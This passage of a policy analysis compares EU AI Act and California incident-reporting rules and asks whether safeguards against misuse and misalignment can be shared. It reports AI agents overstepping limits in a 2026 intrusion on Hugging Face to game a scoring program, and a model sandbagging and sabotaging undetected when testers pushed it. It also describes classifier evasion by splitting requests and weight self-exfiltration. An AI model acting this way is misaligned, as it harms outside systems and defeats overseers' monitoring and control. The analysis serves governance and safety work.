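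The Code's security rules put people and models in one category, insider threats, which they define as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Examples include senior managers, industrial spies and models that copy out their own weights. The protections include background checks on staff, sandboxes around models and checks for tampering in training data. The definition would also cover a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model, though a background check probably wouldn't stop such an executive.

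One exemption makes more sense for theft than for misalignment. A company need not apply any of these security measures to a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But the exemption also covers the sandboxes against self-exfiltration, and a model can still misbehave when a more capable one is available to download. A separate commitment would still require the company to take whatever safety measures the risk requires.

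### Models that stay inside the company

The Code covers at least some internal use, because "use" includes use by the signatory itself and signatories must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, including during development. But the first full assessment and the report to the AI Office are tied to placing the model on the market, so a model that its developer never sells may never trigger either.

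The Act itself may not cover such a model either. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Apollo Research reads the research exemption more narrowly, as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, but acknowledges that how the Act applies to general-purpose models in internal use is still uncertain.

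The Commission's guidelines fill part of the gap. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the internal processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

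One of the two models in the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so Sol was still covered when OpenAI reduced its refusals for a test. The other, a research model, was never meant for release, so OpenAI has a better argument that it was exempt. The guidelines' reference to people's rights might still bring it under the rules if the agents copied data about people in the EU, but that wording fits a planned use better than an accident.

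### Which incidents companies must report

A company may have to report an incident even if nobody is hurt. The Code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm and start when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within | Physical injury needed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
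| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights by a thief or the model itself | 5 days | No |
| A death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | No; harm to mental health also counts |

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. California's deadline would have been ten days later if the incident had been reportable there. The final report must analyse the cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. The AI Office should then be able to tell whether a person ordered the harm, which California's reporting form doesn't have to establish.

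The Act itself may not make every serious breach reportable. A compliance guide from Agent Liability EU lists the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident: death or serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental-rights duties, and serious damage to property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches aren't a separate category, and the Act's definition of a term overrides the Code's. The theft of personal data might count as a violation of fundamental-rights duties, but an intrusion that exposed no personal data and damaged nothing might not qualify as a serious incident.

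Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required the Hugging Face intrusion to be reported but may not require reports of similar incidents in future. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks the Act may not have required a report even in this case.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), summarising the Commission's guidance on the Act's general reporting rule, describes a reportable incident as one that starts with a malfunction. That description may not cover misuse, because a model that gives a criminal the help he asked for hasn't obviously malfunctioned. The Act's own definition is broader, since it refers to "an incident or malfunctioning", and the Code requires only that the model's involvement led to the harm.

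### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, far above California's penalties.

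The AI Office has far fewer people than its task seems to need. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people work in its evaluation unit. The chapter's drafters had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit.

GGI's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* notes that Anthropic signed the Code and that the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. OpenAI and Google also signed. In 2025, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted the commitments on these four risks but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign any of it. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

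The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

In October, the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to intrusions by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says the office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI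 must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Requests for information are an early step, well short of a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

The office has also had trouble getting information promptly. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. OpenAI disclosed that incident to the AI Office. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the company had filed no formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

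On 28 October, the European Commission published guidance on a different part of the Code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which analyses who inside a company should be responsible for managing risk. One way to meet the Code's commitment on this is to have risk monitored by an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. Clearer responsibilities might have helped OpenAI before the intrusion, but it would still be unclear whether an internal test falls under the Act.

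The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, doesn't appear to have changed the duties for models with systemic risk. The changes 高 lists are later dates for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, and a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Before the amendment passed, the European Commission described a plan to give the AI Office central oversight of systems built on general-purpose models. That would affect who supervises those systems, but not what Article 55 requires of a model's developer.

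### Compared with California's definition

The EU and California differ most in how they treat attacks like the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, which probably falls outside California's definition. The EU counts such an attack as cyber offence no matter how many steps a person approves, and a serious breach might have to be reported within five days.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise the American state laws for setting reporting conditions that nobody can check until an investigation is under way. Without the details a report is supposed to provide, for example, it may be impossible to know whether a model deceived its developer. They would base reporting on what governments could learn from an incident, including unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards. The Code comes closer to their proposal because a company has to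 report a serious breach before it knows why the model acted as it did.

The EU's approach is less predictable than California's. California's definition sets numerical limits, while European companies have to decide for themselves what is "serious" or "acceptable", and the AI Office or a court may later disagree. This leaves more room for argument over a small intrusion, but it also lets the AI Office question a company about a danger that legislators didn't foresee.

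California may have stronger rules than the EU for a model that a company never sells, because it requires summaries of internal risk even if the model isn't released. The EU requires the equivalent report only when a model goes on the market.

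## Whether one set of safeguards could cover both risks

The EU's Code puts misuse and misalignment through the same risk assessment, but companies still design most of their safeguards for one or the other. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo asked whether the field should stop using the distinction, though he called the talk a provocation. The other speakers at the event disagreed about whether there were three or four types of AI risk, but all included these two.

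### The same conduct after the first step

Ngo's argument begins with the change from tools to agents. Someone who wants to misuse an agent gives it an order and lets it work alone. He thinks this case will be identical in many ways to one where the agent chose the harmful goal itself, "except for the very first bit".

The Hugging Face intrusion supports him, at least from the victim's side, since Hugging Face's staff first suspected something closer to misuse.

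Ngo also argues that engineers who try hard to prevent misuse end up doing much of the work that misalignment requires. He gives several pairs of problems:

- Monitoring: a developer has to watch what users ask for and what models do, and much of the equipment is the same.
- Hidden triggers: a deceptive model might behave well until some situation leads it to change course, and a model that an insider has tampered with might behave well until it receives a secret signal. In both cases, researchers are looking for inputs that radically change its behaviour.
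- Harmful messages: one AI might send another a message that makes it misbehave. This resembles a jailbreak, except that a person usually writes the jailbreak.

The last pair was mostly hypothetical in 2024, but messages between agents helped to spread the attack on Hugging Face in 2026.

### Small actors, large actors and "misaligned coalitions"

Ngo thinks the size of the actor matters more for governments than whether the danger starts with a person or a model. If terrorists are the main concern in biological weapons, publishing a model's weights looks reckless. But he thinks military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Publishing them might then help defenders more than attackers. Two kinds of misuse could therefore call for opposite policies.

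He makes the same point about misalignment. A misaligned model on a single server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that serves a million people or one that a major military uses widely.

Ngo would therefore plan for "misaligned coalitions", which he defines as groups of people and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations would count. He argues that outsiders usually don't need to know whether the people or the AIs are in charge. Small coalitions are the main worry if powerful AI spreads widely, and large ones are if a few organisations control it. He feared that people working on AI safety would split along party lines over which worry mattered more.

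The idea works well for a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights. It also covers a chief executive who trains a secretly loyal model, a case that DeepMind's definitions may miss. But it fits the known incidents of 2026 poorly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a scoring program, and the office worker's agent is trying to get a price list. Neither is trying to gain power, so a developer would need another category for agents that just overstep their limits.

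It also leaves out carelessness. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, an essay about a similar distinction ("x-risk" means existential risk), points out that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. "Accident" makes the result sound unpredictable, while "misuse" suggests that someone intended harm. A company that rushes out a dangerous model to stay ahead of its rivals fits neither description. If it breaks no law, it isn't obviously a misaligned coalition either.

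### Why one set of safeguards would leave holes

Shah and colleagues separated misuse from misalignment because defending against a bad person differs a great deal from defending against a bad model, and that is the best reply to Ngo. The first step may be a small part of what happens, but it determines whether the developer has to stop a person or a model.

A criminal works from outside the developer, and Shah and colleagues warn that he can switch to a less secure system if one developer adds safeguards and others don't. A misaligned model can't easily move to a competitor, but it may already be working inside the developer's network, perhaps on the software meant to restrain it. However, the developer can retrain the model.

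Safeguards against misuse can wait until just before a developer has customers, but safeguards against misalignment are needed earlier because a model can do damage during training. A single deadline at release would therefore be too late to prevent that damage, while a single deadline before training would require the developer to complete its customer screening for a product that might never exist.

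Evidence of safety against one risk is also poor evidence of safety against the other. An agent that has withstood thousands of hours of jailbreak attempts may still misbehave when working for an honest office worker, and a criminal might still be able to jailbreak one with a long record of good behaviour. A combined safety case could look strong because of its evidence on one risk and hide a gap in its evidence on the other.

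These are good reasons to keep different safeguards, but the same rules could still determine when a developer needs them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra each require protection against both people and models.

### What the two risks can share

The tools overlap most in detection. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers can use classifiers, probes and similar methods against both misuse and misalignment. Probes may be especially useful for misalignment, because they can detect a problem inside the model when the request and the answer both look harmless.

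Tools used against both risks can also have the same weaknesses against both. The Forum warns that an attacker can get past some classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Agents that divide an attack among themselves pose much the same problem, even if none of them is trying to hide.

OpenAI tested the overlap more directly after the Hugging Face intrusion. In its technical report, OpenAI examined how safeguards from its products would have dealt with the agents' conduct:

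- The classifiers that screen customers' hacking requests would have flagged the agents' high-risk output as unsafe.
- The standing instructions and agent software from its products could cut the tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold, according to preliminary experiments.
- Auto-Review, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

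This is weaker evidence for a common set of safeguards than it seems. Of these measures, only the classifiers are mainly a defence against misuse. The agents' task in ExploitGym was to attack software, so the classifiers would probably have flagged even an agent that did the exercise honestly, and would have prevented the intrusion by stopping the test. The other two measures exist to keep an agent within its limits, so their success mostly shows that OpenAI already had useful safeguards against misalignment and hadn't used them here.

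The hundredfold reduction is still large. If it had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, it would have left about seven. Seven agents might have achieved much less than 700 did, but one agent supplied the others with 14 sets of exposed Hugging Face login details.

OpenAI later wrote that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. But a safeguard that only raises an alarm can prevent an incident only if people act on the alarm, and in June staff had let a similar test continue after an alert.

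Securing the weights helps against thieves and against a model that tries to copy itself to outside computers. It does little to prevent harm that doesn't require a copy of the weights. The man with the virus only needs an answer from the product, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on OpenAI's own computers.

Better security at the target would help no matter who the attacker is. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, companies that offer AI products and users to secure the systems they control. If the hospital supplier repaired its login page, it would keep out both the criminal's agent and the office worker's. The supplier would have to pay for the repair, even though it may have had nothing to do with either agent.

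Training can also guard against both risks. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories in which an AI follows Anthropic's constitution, then used them to train a small add-on for other models. They then subtracted the effect of a second add-on, trained on texts about careful work with no moral content, to isolate the constitution's contribution.

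Although the training texts contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks, the add-on raised one small model's success in resisting multi-message jailbreaks by about 30 percentage points. In simulated office work, it almost stopped the model from leaking embarrassing information to reach a goal or avoid a shutdown. But the model also refused 10–18 percentage points more harmless requests and got worse at programming and using tools. Lowet and Kurzeja tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and the effects were less consistent in other model families.

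Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that alignment makes misuse easier, and they recommend using control methods against misuse as well as misalignment. Control means supervising and restricting a model as if it might be untrustworthy. For example, an agent that can't send data outside the company can't leak it for a thief or for its own purposes.

Developers can also reuse some of their misuse testing for misalignment. Shah and colleagues describe "control evaluations", in which the model takes the attacker's place, as an extension of misuse red-teaming.

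### Where sharing stops

An identity check verifies the user but doesn't restrict the model. The Frontier Model Forum groups user verification and model permissions as access controls, but recommends permissions and sandboxes especially for misalignment.

Alignment has the opposite limit, since it doesn't stop a user who hides a harmful purpose well. A well-aligned model deceived by the Chinese spies' cover story would have helped them, just as it should help a real security tester. The jailbreaks that Lowet and Kurzeja used had openly harmful goals, so their results don't show that better values would help a model detect a good cover story.

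A tool that could address both risks may also go unused where no rule requires it. Google requires deployment mitigations for misuse only when a model is deployed externally, so a classifier labelled as a misuse mitigation might not run inside the company, even if it could catch both an employee's crime and a model's own attack.

### Three other triggers for safeguards

A developer or lawmaker could keep separate safeguards but stop using the labels to decide when they apply. Safeguards could instead depend on one of these facts:

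- Capability plus autonomy: the model can do serious damage and can work for a long time without a person's help.
- Conduct: the model has crossed a specified boundary, such as entering a computer system without the owner's permission.
- Access: a person or model can reach something sensitive, such as customer records, the open internet or a model's weights.

The table applies each trigger to the four kinds of hybrid case.

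| Case | Capability plus autonomy | Conduct | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy gives the orders and the model does most of the work | Caught if the model could have worked alone, even if the spy approved key steps | Caught if the developer can tell that the target hasn't agreed | Partly caught; the spy may supply his own tools |
| An honest tester's agent attacks outsiders | Caught | Caught after the first visible breach | Caught if the agent has internet access |
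| Planted text hijacks a fairly weak agent | Missed | Caught once the agent does something forbidden | Caught if the agent can reach sensitive data |
| An insider tampers with a model | Caught if the model is capable enough and the rule covers internal use | Caught only if the rule also covers staff | Caught, unless the insider controls the access rules |

### Capability plus autonomy

OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity already works roughly this way, because a model reaches that level only if it can attack well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes stronger protection against harmful cyber actions, "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment". It also mentions an alignment test that can block a model from internal use.

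Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, this trigger depends on what the model could do alone, so an attack stays in scope even if a criminal closely supervises the model.

But someone has to measure autonomy, and OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project in February arose partly because the company had no robust test for it. A rule could presume that a highly capable model is autonomous until the developer shows otherwise. OpenAI's August monitoring rule is simpler still. In training and evaluations, it depends only on tool use and on whether a model is at least as capable as Sol, so no one has to prove autonomy first.

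The trigger also has to apply before testing is complete, because the tests can be dangerous themselves.

Safeguards triggered by a model's abilities also burden well-behaved models and honest users. Astra did not try to attack the planted targets in OpenAI's tests, but its abilities still led to delays and extra monitoring. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people doing defensive security work. The safeguards also don't protect a company whose agent is connected to many systems and follows instructions on a malicious web page, if the agent is too weak to trigger them.

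### Conduct

A conduct trigger would cover that agent as soon as it sent customer records somewhere it shouldn't. The trigger could also have changed what happened before the Hugging Face intrusion. The first related episode in OpenAI's technical report dates from 8 May, when an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open the files it needed. It tried and failed to break through an internal service to reach the internet.

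OpenAI seems to have pieced that episode together only later, but one of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Under a rule that any such breach stops the work until someone explains it, OpenAI would have had to make a decision at either point, without first establishing whose intention was behind the breach.

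OpenAI now treats a model's behaviour as a reason to publish information. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, and because it covers misalignment, staff presumably still have to decide whether an event counts as misalignment before reporting it under the framework.

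The hardest part is defining the forbidden conduct. A hired security tester and a spy can have an agent do exactly the same things to a network, but the network's owner agreed only to the test. A conduct rule therefore has to depend on the owner's permission, which a developer often can't verify from a conversation. OpenAI says that even in training, it may want a capable agent to find a hidden shortcut, so the line between ingenuity and cheating is hard to draw.

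The rule also depends on detection, because a company can't respond to a breach that its monitors miss. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is better behaved overall but less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

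More monitoring uses more computing power and reduces users' privacy. The Frontier Model Forum notes that comprehensive logs help investigators find patterns that live monitoring misses, but that many users may not want a company to keep their conversations. A conduct trigger could also penalize companies that monitor carefully. A company that searches millions of records will find more breaches than one that searches only a few, and if every breach stops work, it has a reason to search less. A legal rule would therefore need to require a minimum level of monitoring as well as a response to breaches.

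For some harms, responding afterwards is too late. If a model tells the man with the virus what he wants to know, suspending his account doesn't take the answer back.

### Access

An access trigger applies before anything has gone wrong. Since August, OpenAI has required stronger isolation for research jobs that run code written by a model. As worded, the requirement depends on what the job does and doesn't mention intent, so it would apply equally whether a careless researcher, a criminal or the model itself was behind the dangerous code.

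The same rule can apply to people and models. For example, a company could require a second approval before any employee or AI agent changes training data. That would make it harder for an insider to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, and for a model to influence its successor.

An agent's access is probably the best trigger for safeguards against prompt injection, but it creates a lot of work for customers, who set most of an agent's permissions. If a company runs 2,000 agents and needs half an hour to review each one's access, one round of reviews takes 1,000 hours, about half a year of one person's work. Restricting access also makes agents less useful, since an agent that can't read customer records can't answer questions about them.

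The trigger works less well when the danger comes from information the model can provide. The man with the virus needs only a chat window, not a connection to a laboratory or a company network. To stop him, an access rule would have to treat that information as sensitive and decide who may ask for it. The developer would then need to test what information the model can provide and check who he is, which would bring back much of the present system for misuse.
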